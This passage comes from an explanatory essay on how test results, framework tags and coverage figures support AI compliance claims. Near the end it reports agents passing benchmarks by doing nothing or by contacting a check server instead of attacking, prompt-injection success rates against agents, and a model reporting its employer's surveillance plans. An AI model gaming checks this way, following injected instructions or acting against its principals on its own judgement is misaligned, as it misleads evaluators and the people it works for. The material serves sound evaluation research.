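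Drift can also remove a correct tag. Promptfoo puts its excessive-agency plugin under 2.4, which it summarises as safety evaluation. NIST puts safety evaluation under 2.6, where Promptfoo instead has plugins about weapons and unsafe practices. A customer therefore gets a tag for production monitoring, which the customer may not do, and no tag for the safety requirement that the plugin is relevant to. Promptfoo also summarises 3.3 and 4.1 in identical words, so a company with one feedback process could appear to meet both, although NIST's 4.1 concerns how an organisation chooses and documents its measurements.

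A summary can also confuse the levels of a framework. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026), an assessment of its toolkit for governing AI agents, refers to "all 19 subcategories" across the four functions. NIST's framework has 19 categories, which contain 72 subcategories. Microsoft tells organisations to carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors, but a reader who took the phrase literally would think the framework had only about a quarter of its actual subcategories.

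Checking the version of a framework prevents some of these errors. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, numbers the same requirements differently in versions 3.2.1 and 4. DefectDojo skips a tag from the older version because it would point to the wrong requirement. A version check can't catch a bad paraphrase, though, because the number is still right. Displaying the official text next to the tag would let readers see where the paraphrase differs.

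### Chains of crosswalks

Companies often have to follow several frameworks, and crosswalks save them from starting again with each one. A simple crosswalk records only that two items are related. As Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) explain in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, a report for NIST, many existing mappings don't indicate whether the items are equivalent, one helps achieve the other, or they merely overlap.

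Scarfone and colleagues therefore define five relationship types, borrowed from set theory. Item A can be a *subset of* item B, be a *superset of* it, be *equal* to it, *intersect with* it, or have *no relationship* to it. "Intersects with" means the items share some content and each has content the other lacks. The label doesn't indicate which content they share.

The type of relationship matters when someone joins two mappings through a shared item. If A is a subset of B, and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. But A can overlap B, and B can overlap C, without A overlapping C. For example, if A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, then A and C have nothing in common.

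A real example is control IAO-02.2, "Specialized Assessments", in the Secure Controls Framework, a free catalogue of more than 1,500 controls with mappings to many other frameworks. The control covers many subjects, including mobile devices, insider threats, performance and load testing, and AI. The framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) lists it as intersecting with MEASURE 3.2, which requires an organisation to consider how to track AI risks that are difficult to measure. The framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-53 R 5.2* (2026) lists the same control as intersecting with CA-2(2), an item in NIST's general catalogue that includes load testing as an option.

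A test that shows a company's server can handle ten thousand users at once belongs under CA-2(2), and the load-testing part of IAO-02.2 covers it. A program that follows the links from CA-2(2) through IAO-02.2 will also give the test a MEASURE 3.2 tag, even though the test has no bearing on how the company tracks AI risks.

A chain of mappings can link two quite different requirements even when every link is marked "equal". The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* defines equal items as the same, "although not necessarily identical". Its mapping of the AI framework marks both MEASURE 2.2 and MEASURE 3.1 as equal to a control called AAT-17, on preventing harm by identifying and tracking risks. Following both links would make the two measures equal to each other, although MEASURE 2.2 concerns evaluations that involve human subjects and MEASURE 3.1 concerns tracking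 AI risks over time. Unlike mathematical equality, "equal" here expresses an expert's judgement that two items are similar enough, so small differences can add up to a large one over several links.

STIG Viewer, a website that displays controls and checklist rules, publishes such chains. Its *Threat Modeling* page connects a control about identifying threats to software with a rule about yearly tests of secure start-up and shutdown, through three mappings. The site gives this path a confidence of 0.50, although two of its three links are only "related". Shorter paths with one such link also get 0.50. If 0.50 were the probability that a "related" link is sound, and the links were independent, the probability that both "related" links in this path are sound would be 0.25.

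Broad controls spread tags especially widely. STIG Viewer's *Specialized Assessments* links IAO-02.2 to two NIST controls, 28 of DISA's finer-grained identifiers and one checklist rule. A program that copied tags across every link could add 31 tags to the load test without anyone running another test.

NIST cautions against using chains this way. In *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) describe a NIST tool that finds possible relationships between two documents through a third. They say its results are neither verified nor authoritative. Even if the relationship it finds between two items is "equal", implementing one does not imply compliance with the other.

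Even if controls A and C overlap, a test of A may concern a part of A that lies outside C, so someone still has to compare the test itself with C.

### Support for a whole control and for its parts

Inflation is persuasive partly because evidence for one part of a control can be evidence for the whole. The mistake is to then treat it as evidence for the other parts.

Suppose a control has two parts. H is the claim that the appointment assistant does not pretend to have abilities it lacks, and X is the claim that users have a way to report problems. An assessor initially gives H a probability of 0.6 and X a probability of 0.5. The two are independent, and X has no effect on the test. The assistant passes with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.15 if H is false. After a pass, the probability of H is

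P(H | pass) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4) = 0.9.

The pass raises the probability of "H and X" from 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the whole control is more likely to hold. But the probability of X is still 0.5, because the test provides no information about how users report problems.

Philosophers of science call this the *tacking problem*. If evidence supports a hypothesis, it also supports that hypothesis with any unrelated claim tacked on. A control that joins several requirements with "and" is such a combination.

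The next step would be valid under Carl Hempel's *special consequence condition*. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation* (1945), Hempel suggested that evidence which confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows logically from it. X follows from "H and X", so the pass would confirm X. But the numbers are a counterexample to this principle if "confirms" means "makes more probable".

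Rudolf Carnap later distinguished this meaning from another, in which evidence confirms a claim by making it highly probable. Hempel's principle does hold for a fixed threshold of probability. If "H and X" has a probability of at least 0.95, so does X. An assessor who has established a whole control can therefore rely on each of its parts. But no number of passes on the excessive-agency test can establish this control, because "H and X" can't be more probable than X alone. Its probability can't rise above 0.5 until somebody checks how users report problems.

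Hempel also saw the danger of combining his principle with its converse, that evidence for a hypothesis supports any hypothesis that implies it. Evidence for H would then support "H and X" and, by his principle, X, whatever X was. Linking a test to a requirement through a broad control involves nearly the same two steps. The load test bears on one subject in IAO-02.2, so it gets the tag for the whole control. The program then follows that tag to a requirement connected with a different subject.

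In practice, X and H may not be independent. A company that tests its assistant carefully may also be more likely to handle complaints properly. If so, the test is slight evidence for X, but most of that evidence comes from the fact that the company ran the test at all, and other signs of diligence would be equally good evidence. An assessor who relies on this connection should state it so that others can judge how weak it is.

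### Tags as an index

Defenders of these tables can reply that a tag helps people find evidence, which they judge later. An auditor with 22 subcategories and hundreds of tests needs a starting point, and Keller and colleagues recommend using chains of mappings to find one. In their example, a requirement to keep an inventory of a system leads through one NIST control to four items in another framework, and the analyst then concentrates on comparing those four.

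Generous tagging makes sense in an index, because a wrong tag only wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, while a missing tag may hide the only relevant test. In a compliance report, a wrong tag is worse than a missing one because it can stop people from looking for more evidence. A table that works well as an index can therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether a control holds.

DefectDojo keeps the two uses partly separate. It labels its coverage view as advisory and adds, "It is not an attestation that a control is implemented or effective." A language model's suggestion appears next to a finding with the model's confidence, but it doesn't count as evidence until a person confirms it. If the person rejects it, the program never suggests that control for that finding again. The default tags need no confirmation, although they may involve less thought about the individual finding than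 a suggestion does.

DefectDojo also records who changed a tag, what they changed and when, though a later reader would still need to know why. Scarfone and colleagues advise experts to write down the reason for each relationship and to have other experts review a sample, which reduces the effect of one person's bias. Their method can connect tests to requirements as well as one framework to another. In one of their examples, a developer maps test results for an encryption module to the requirements of a federal standard.

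For the sandbox, an entry of this kind might look like this.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control and edition | 03.13.06, in the 2024 assessment manual |
| Part tested | Denying network traffic by default |
| Reason for the link | The script tried to reach an outside web server, which a sandbox that allowed traffic by default would have let it do |
| Parts not tested | Exceptions to the rule; other routes, such as name lookups |
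| Who judged it | The engineer who wrote the script, with a reviewer from another team, and the date |

A reviewer can disagree with an entry like this, which is hardly possible with a bare number. The reviewer might point out that the reason assumes the outside server was running. An engineer who had to write such an entry linking the excessive-agency test to MEASURE 4.1 would have to explain how an assistant's answers about appointments relate to whether the company consulted domain experts, and would probably delete the tag instead.

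## What coverage figures count and what they leave out

Once tests have tags, a program can calculate *coverage*, the percentage of listed controls that have at least one test. Coverage of 100 per cent doesn't prove that every control on the list holds, though a manager may read it that way. The conclusions it supports depend on who wrote the list and on how little a test has to do to count as covering a control.

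### Four kinds of coverage

| Kind | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Control coverage | Controls whose tag appears on at least one test | All controls in the framework, or all that the organisation considers applicable |
| Requirement coverage | Separate demands that at least one test addresses | All separate demands in the text, such as determination statements or articles of a law |
| Code coverage | Parts of the program that ran during the tests | All parts of that kind, such as executable statements or branches |
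| Hazard coverage | Hazards that at least one test looks for | All hazards that somebody has listed |

The same tests can produce different coverage figures. Suppose the company with the sandbox must meet only two requirements, 03.13.06 on network traffic and 03.01.06 on privileged accounts, and has one test for each. Its control coverage is 100 per cent. NIST's manual divides the two requirements into five determination statements, and each test addresses a different one, so requirement coverage is 40 per cent. An analyst lists four ways for data to leave the sandbox: web connections, name lookups, a shared folder and the status line that customers see. The script tries only web connections, so hazard coverage is 25 per cent. Code coverage would differ again because it depends on how much of the firewall's program ran during the ten attempts.

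Test quality does not affect any of these figures. A company could write 22 tests that each check only whether its assistant returns an answer, tag each one with a different MEASURE subcategory, and reach 100 per cent control coverage. With tag inflation it would need even fewer tests. Promptfoo's excessive-agency plugin has tags for 13 of the 22 subcategories, so it produces 59 per cent coverage by itself. Coverage also stays the same whether the tests pass or fail, which is why dashboards usually combine it with test results.

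### The compliance percentage in Heimdall

MITRE, the organisation behind one of the attack catalogues that Dreadnode uses, also provides Heimdall, a program for viewing the results of automated security checks. According to MITRE's *Visualize Results*, a page from a training course, Heimdall calculates overall compliance as

compliance = passed / (passed + failed + not reviewed + errors).

The formula leaves out checks marked "not applicable". In the course's example, compliance is 46.77 per cent. The smallest whole numbers that give this figure are 29 passes out of 62 checks.

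Counting unreviewed checks and errors against the system is cautious. NIST's assessors do much the same when they withhold "satisfied" from a control they have too little information about. The compliance figure can still mislead, because checks labelled "not applicable" are left out of the total. Suppose ten of the 62 checks are unreviewed, and somebody relabels them as not applicable. Compliance rises from 29/62 (46.8 per cent) to 29/52 (55.8 per cent), although nobody has changed the system or looked at the ten checks. Relabelling can also be correct, since a rule about a web server's log files doesn't apply to a machine without a web server. The percentage is the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how many checks the organisation excluded and why.

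Heimdall also calls a single check a "control". One check in the example, V-41670, concerns who may read a web server's log files, and it fails if any test inside it fails. The controls in NIST's general catalogue appear in a separate chart, which groups the checks by NIST control. The 46.77 per cent is therefore not the share of NIST controls that the system meets.

The formula counts checks, and several checks can belong to one framework control. If a company has 30 checks on passwords and one on network traffic, and only the network check fails, the formula gives 96.8 per cent even though the company has failed one of the two controls. A control with no checks doesn't enter the formula, so the figure is a pass rate only for the checks that exist. A user has to look for missing checks in the chart of NIST controls.

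### Code coverage and finding faults

Nobody seems to have measured how well control coverage predicts whether controls work, but software engineers have long studied a similar question about code. They plant small faults in copies of a program, count how many of the faulty copies a *test suite* (a collection of tests) detects, and compare that count with the suite's coverage.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether test suites with more coverage find more faults in five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests, including 1,000 suites of three tests, 1,000 of ten, 1,000 of thirty and so on. For each suite they measured the share of executable statements that ran, as well as two stricter kinds of coverage. They calculated a rank correlation, which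 is 1 if the suites with more coverage always find more faults and 0 if there is no such tendency.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of all sizes together, the correlation between statement coverage and the share of planted faults found was between 0.81 and 0.95. But large suites tend to run more code and find more faults. When they compared only suites of equal size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. The stricter kinds of coverage were hardly better predictors.

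A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, for example if it never checks the value the line calculates. In one of the five programs, the suites with more coverage found a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran. Those suites included tests that ran a lot of code but detected few faults.

Coverage can be an even worse guide when it becomes the goal. Aviation standards require high coverage for critical software, and tools can now generate tests to reach it. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues examined such tests on seven systems: four from aircraft, a model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They planted 250 faults in each system and compared the generated suites with random suites of equal size.

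For one part of a cockpit display, the generated tests achieved 100 per cent *decision coverage*, meaning that every true-or-false decision in the program came out true at least once and false at least once. When the tests checked only the program's outputs, as is usual, they found 13.1 per cent of the faults, while random tests found 32.2 per cent. The generated tests were short and did just enough to reach each decision, so the effect of a fault often never reached an output.

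The docking system gave the opposite result. Much of its behaviour starts only under very specific conditions, which random tests rarely meet. The generated tests found 20.1 per cent of the faults, and the random tests found 2.0 per cent. Coverage was therefore worth pursuing in this system, but tests with 98 per cent decision coverage still missed four-fifths of the planted faults.

Gay and colleagues also tried a kind of coverage that requires the effect of each condition to reach an output. Tests generated to meet this requirement found 90.5 per cent of the faults in the cockpit display. These suites were larger, though, and random suites of the same size found 83.5 per cent. The output requirement helped, but much of the improvement came from running more tests.

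The infusion pump also had ten real faults from an earlier version. Many were omissions. For instance, the developers hadn't handled a request to start an infusion arriving together with a request to cancel it. Code coverage can't point to such a fault, because it measures only how much of the existing code the tests run.

Rahul Gopinath and colleagues drew a less pessimistic conclusion in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared about 250 Java projects, instead of comparing many suites for the same project. Statement coverage was a good predictor of the share of planted faults found, and better than stricter kinds of coverage. They argued that this comparison is closer to practice, since developers usually have one suite and want to know how good it is.

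In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues rejected the comparison of random test suites of equal size. Their co-author Holmes had helped make that comparison in 2014. They argued that developers write tests to exercise the program's behaviour, and that the number of tests follows from that. Size and coverage also rise together, so fixing the size leaves little variation in coverage, which partly explains why the correlation between coverage and fault detection falls.

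In an experiment on 231 real faults, coverage was useful for choosing which test to add next but unreliable for deciding which tests to remove. Suites built by adding a test only if it increased coverage were more likely to detect a given fault than random suites of the same size. But when the researchers cut the developers' full suites, all of which had detected the fault, down to smaller ones with the same coverage, many of the smaller suites no longer detected it.

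The dispute is mostly about how strongly coverage correlates with fault finding. Neither side's results justify treating full coverage as proof that a program has no faults. Control coverage is probably an even weaker guide, because a coverage tool records which lines ran, whereas a tag records only that a person or a program marked a test as relevant.

### Public benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

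Much the same is true of a hazard list for AI models. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities for developers to consider. A capability is something a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as making up facts.

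In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this list is tested by public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. They selected five that seemed relevant to the list from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer benchmark did better. The six contain 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted all of them and could match a question to several items on the list or to none.

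To check the sorting, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Prandi and colleagues compared three language models' labels with the experts' and chose the model that agreed best. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact), 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance and 17.2 per cent concerned discriminatory bias. These shares overlap because some questions had more than one label. No questions covered three of the capabilities (evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research) or two of the propensities (colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them).

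At least one question therefore touched 17 of the 22 items, which is 77 per cent coverage. Five of those 17 barely qualify:

| Item | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Pursuing goals or power in harmful ways | 15 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |

If the five items with so few questions didn't count, coverage would fall to 55 per cent.

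A capability can also have many questions that don't test it. The best-covered capability was processing several kinds of data, such as text and images, with 9,502 questions. Most of them only describe a picture or diagram in words, so a model that can't process images could answer them. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions into broader risks and found 844 relevant to losing control of an AI system. Of these, 813 were labeled "misalignment with human intent", and most of those were exam questions about ethical theories, which a model could answer correctly while still deceiving its users.

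Some of the gaps reflect the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they judged them to have little direct relevance to safety, though these might have counted as coverage of automated AI research or tool use. SecureBio, a source of biological risk tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used, was on the initial list but not among the final six. The researchers also acknowledge that developers commission confidential evaluations from outside specialists. Their result concerns six public benchmarks in 2025, and a developer that relied only on those would have had no evidence about several serious risks.

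The validation is also weaker for rare items than the overall agreement suggests. A sample of 597 questions would probably include almost none of the 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, so the agreement comes mainly from common items such as bias. The model missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts assigned. An item reported as having zero questions may therefore have a handful, but even a few dozen missed questions would leave it thinly tested.

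### What compliance checkers ask about

Tools meant to help organisations comply with the AI Act also have gaps. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 such tools, selected from 45 they inspected in September 2025. Most are online questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse documents or model outputs. They checked which of 18 articles of the Act each tool covered. This is a form of requirement coverage in which a question or an explanation, rather than a test, covers each article.

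| Subject of the article | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
| Data governance | 5 |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Assessing the impact on fundamental rights | 3 |

Most of the tools help a company identify its system's risk category. Far fewer deal with the duties that follow, which require evidence about data, logs and security measures that a few multiple-choice questions can't provide. Tao and colleagues point out that a tool designed only to classify risk may still work as intended. But a company could mistake the resulting report for evidence that it complies, when nobody has examined its safeguards. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

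High coverage did not guarantee a correct answer either. One of the chatbots, EU AI Act Insight GPT, covered at least 17 of the 18 articles, because a chatbot can discuss almost any provision when asked. But given the same prompt about the same system, it wrongly classified the system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5.

The researchers also had eight questionnaire tools assess six invented cases, which produced 48 reports. On average, 65 per cent of a report's sentences contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some of this caution is appropriate in legal matters, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact that would settle the question. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 contained no instruction for the user to carry out. A report can therefore mention a duty, and so count as covering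 it, without helping anyone fulfil it.

### Why an empty cell is still useful

The best argument for measuring coverage is that it can reveal gaps in testing. If no test touches part of a control, no test can have found a fault there, and premise 2, that the tests reach every part of what the control demands, is false. A filled cell in a coverage table shows only that somebody linked at least one test to the item. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly conclude that low code coverage may indicate an inadequate test suite, but high coverage doesn't show that the suite is effective.

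An empty cell gives the assessor a reason to ask what other evidence there is. It doesn't show that the control has failed, or even that evidence is lacking, because a policy review or an interview with an administrator may have settled the matter.

Coverage stops showing where evidence is missing when it becomes a target, because an engineer who must reach 100 per cent can fill the last cells with trivial tests or add more tags to old ones. Gay and colleagues recommend writing the tests by some other method first, then using coverage to find untested code. In their experiments, random suites trimmed without losing coverage usually found as many faults as other random suites of the same size, and sometimes more. Generous tagging also fills cells that should be empty, so a team that wants to find gaps needs stricter tags than one that wants an index.

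The list must also be made independently of the tests. If the engineer listed the sandbox's ways out by looking at what the script already tries, hazard coverage would be 100 per cent regardless of how many routes the script missed. The analyst who worked from the design found four routes, but the calculation would still omit a fifth that nobody thought of. Reporting "web connections tested; name lookups, shared folder and status line not tested" is more useful than reporting "25 per cent", because the engineer then knows which tests to write next and a reviewer can notice that a route is missing from the list.

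## Whether the test would have failed if the control did not hold

A test that could never have failed still fills its cell in a coverage table. The sandbox script is such a test when the outside web server is switched off. Premise 3 excludes these tests by requiring that the test would probably have failed if the control did not hold. Most real tests are neither useless nor decisive, so it helps to quantify how well a test meets this premise.

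### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable a pass is in the two cases:

LR = P(pass if the control holds) / P(pass if the control does not hold).

The odds that a control holds are the probability that it holds divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × LR.

A passing test multiplies the odds that the control holds by a ratio: the probability of a pass if the control holds, divided by the probability of a pass if it doesn't. In Rushby's invented example the ratio is about 3, so a pass turns odds of 66 to 1 into about 200 to 1. If the ratio is 1, the pass is *vacuous*, meaning that it was equally likely whether or not the control held and doesn't change the odds.

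Suppose that before the test, the engineer gives a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, to the narrow claim that the sandbox blocks connections to outside web servers. A sandbox that blocks them always passes. When the laboratory's network is working, a sandbox that doesn't block them still passes 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because the web server is overloaded. When the network is down, every sandbox passes, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent.

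Usually the engineer doesn't know the state of the network. If it is down 10 per cent of the time, an open sandbox passes with probability

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118.

The ratio is then 1/0.118, or about 8.5, and the pass raises the probability to 97 per cent. Even if more attempts reduced the 2 per cent to zero, an open sandbox would still pass whenever the network was down, so the ratio could not exceed 10.

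### Running the test where it should fail

Scientists use a *positive control*, which is unrelated to a safety control, to check that a test can detect what it is meant to detect. For example, a laboratory that tests drinking water for bacteria also runs the test on a sample to which it has added bacteria. If the test doesn't detect them, a clean result for the drinking water isn't evidence that the water is free of bacteria.

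The engineer can run the same script on a machine outside the sandbox but on the same network, where nothing should block the connections. This assumes the outside attempts fail only if the network is down, and that the network doesn't change between runs.

| What the engineer knows | Chance that an open sandbox passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
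| The outside attempts failed too | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Nobody made outside attempts | 11.8% | 8.5 | 97.1% |
| The outside attempts succeeded | 2% | 50 | 99.5% |

One extra run, which takes a few seconds, raises the ratio from 8.5 to 50. It can also reveal that the pass was worthless.

But the outside machine differs from the sandbox in more than its firewall. If the sandbox lacks a software library that the script needs, the script will fail there and work outside. A 1 per cent chance of such a fault lowers the ratio from 50 to about 34. A closer positive control is a copy of the sandbox with no agent or private data in it. The engineer changes only the firewall rule in the copy. If the script connects from the copy but not from the sandbox, the rule is almost certainly the reason.

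### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without using probabilities of hypotheses. According to *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test. The data must fit the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim had been false. For a test that can only pass or fail, the severity of a pass is

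P(fail if the control does not hold) = 1 − P(pass if the control does not hold).

The severities for the three rows of the table are 0, 88.2 and 98 per cent, so Mayo and a supporter of likelihood ratios would agree about the dead network, but they disagree about what else an assessor needs to know.

The main difficulty for the likelihood account is that "the control does not hold" covers many faults. A missing firewall and an open route for name lookups both break the full ban on outbound connections. The probability that a faulty sandbox passes is an average over these faults, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose the network is working, nine in ten faulty sandboxes lack a firewall, and the rest leak through name lookups. The likelihood ratio for the full ban is then about 8.5. If the two faults are equally common, it is about 2. Engineers seldom have good grounds for choosing one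 set of weights over another.

Mayo avoids the weights by testing narrow claims one at a time. The ten attempts, with a positive control, are a severe test of the claim "the sandbox blocks web connections", but they don't test "the sandbox blocks name lookups". Mayo's approach is easier to defend than an average, but it leaves the full rule unsupported until somebody has tested for every way of breaking it.

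Severity ignores how probable the claim was before the test, an objection the philosopher Colin Howson pressed against Mayo. A careless supplier might sell 1,000 sandboxes of which only 10 are closed. If all 10 pass, along with about 20 of the 990 open ones, each pass has a severity of 98 per cent, yet two-thirds of the sandboxes that passed are open. Mayo replies that severity measures how well somebody has tested a particular claim, and that the supplier's record is no substitute for testing this sandbox. That is a fair answer for someone judging the test, but a buyer deciding whether to use the sandbox would be unwise to ignore the supplier's record.

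For anyone designing a test, the dispute matters less, since both accounts recommend making it harder for a faulty system to pass.

### How other fields find tests that cannot fail

Hardware engineers encountered vacuous passes in *model checking*, in which a program examines every state that a model of a design can reach to decide whether a rule always holds. For example, the rule "every request is eventually acknowledged" passes vacuously if no request can ever occur. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20 per cent of the rules passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the model of the design's surroundings.

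Their method replaces part of the rule with something that should make the rule false. For example, "every request is followed by an acknowledgement" becomes "every request is followed by something impossible". If the altered rule also holds, the design never produces a request. If only the original rule holds, their program can supply an example run in which a request occurs and the acknowledgement follows. Similarly, in the sandbox test, a grader that checked only that no connection succeeded would pass a script that crashed before its first attempt. The company's grader avoids this by requiring ten errors, although it can't tell why each error occurred.

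Software engineers can improve their own tests with planted faults like those that Inozemtseva and Holmes used to compare test suites, a method called *mutation testing*. Each altered copy of the program is a *mutant*, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. For the sandbox, an engineer could make five faulty copies:

- one without the firewall's final "reject everything else" rule
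- one that allows web connections to any address
- one that forwards name lookups
- one that lets outsiders read the shared folder
- one that allows connections on a single unusual port

The script would detect the first two, for a score of 40 per cent. The three survivors are more useful than the score because each one points to a missing test that the engineer still has to write. Some survivors are harmless because the change doesn't affect behaviour, and someone has to pick these out by hand.

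A mutation score estimates the chance of catching a real fault only if the mutants resemble real faults. René Just and colleagues examined this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73 per cent of the faults, tests that exposed the real fault also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. They did not for the other 27 per cent, which is a reason not to treat a perfect score as proof that the tests would catch a real fault, particularly when the same person wrote both the mutants and the tests.

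Drug researchers face the problem when they hope to find no difference between two treatments. Suppose a trial compares a new drug with an established one, and the two groups of patients improve equally. Either both drugs worked or neither did, perhaps because the patients weren't taking their pills or would have recovered anyway. A badly run trial is more likely to find no difference. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), the international guideline ICH E10, therefore asks whether the trial had *assay sensitivity*, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

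Giving a third group of patients a placebo can settle this. If the established drug works better than the placebo, the trial was able to detect a difference. When withholding treatment would be unethical, researchers have to rely on earlier trials that regularly detected the established drug's effect, and run the new trial in much the same way. According to the guideline, this doesn't work for every illness. In depression, for example, trials of effective drugs often fail to show any benefit over placebo. Similarly, a company that can't safely open its sandbox can point out that the script detected an open firewall last year, but this helps only if the script and the network have not changed much since.

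### Agents that pass because they do nothing

Some AI benchmarks have also produced vacuous passes by rewarding agents for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, and an agent passes these if it leaves the database as it was. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, at 35 per cent.

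An agent that does nothing always passes the impossible tasks, while an agent that understands the ticket rules might still make a mistake. A pass on one of these tasks is therefore no evidence that the agent understands the rules rather than doing nothing, because the likelihood ratio between the two is at most 1.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, an agent could succeed without the ability the task was meant to require, or fail despite having it. Seven of the ten had flawed methods for determining whether an agent had succeeded.

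The checklist also exposed a fault in CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. One attack counted as successful if the website contacted a forbidden outside server. In trial runs, the agents passed this check so consistently that the researchers became suspicious. The agents shared a network with the server and could contact it without attacking the website. After the researchers blocked this direct contact, the agents' success rates fell by 10 per cent.

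Safety tests are especially prone to this because they often count the absence of harm as a pass. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines agents that operate a phone and classifies their behaviour at the decisive moment as safe, unsafe or doing nothing relevant. On 102 hard cases, models from the Gemini, Claude and Seed families did nothing relevant 37 to 44 per cent of the time. When they did act, they acted safely in 82 to 89 per cent of cases. For example, a model near the middle of these ranges might do nothing relevant in 40 per cent of cases and act safely in 85 per cent of the rest. It would then act safely in 51 per cent of all cases and unsafely in 9 per cent, but its pass rate on a test that counted only harm would be 91 per cent.

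Some of the inaction might be caution, for example when an agent hands the decision back to the user. In a larger set of cases, the researchers identified such caution in 98 of 2,390 inactive responses and reclassified those 98 as safe. This raised no model's share of safe responses by more than 4.8 percentage points and did not change the models' safety ranking. Models that were better at using phones in general also tended to avoid the third category, with a correlation of 0.91.

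Weak models can also seem to resist attacks. A *prompt injection* hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for such attacks, found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Something similar can happen when a single model reasons less. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested coding agents that act in the physical world, attacks on GPT-6-Astra succeeded 72 per cent of the time when it reasoned briefly and 94 per cent when it reasoned at length. No model refused a task in any recorded run, so refusals can't explain the lower figure. A company that tested the agent at the low setting and used it at the high one would have mistaken the model's lack of skill for a safeguard.

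*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports both attack success and ordinary task success. Some agents that did poorly at their tasks still carried out a fair number of attacks, so incompetence is not reliable protection. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 did comparatively well at its tasks and had a low rate of successful attacks. That low rate is much better evidence of a safeguard than a low rate from an agent that does poorly at its tasks, because Claude Code was evidently able to act.

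The same reasoning suggests a positive control for an AI safety test, which is to ask the agent to perform the attack's actions for a harmless purpose. If an agent can't send an email when its user asks it to, its failure to send one for an attacker is not evidence that it is secure. The opposite check, removing whatever is supposed to trigger a behaviour, is useful when a test finds something alarming. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a scenario in which Kimi K2.5 reported its employer's surveillance plans in 65 per cent of runs. When the researchers replaced the plans with a mundane document, the figure fell to zero, so the model was responding to the surveillance and not to some other feature of the set-up.

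### Models that recognise a test

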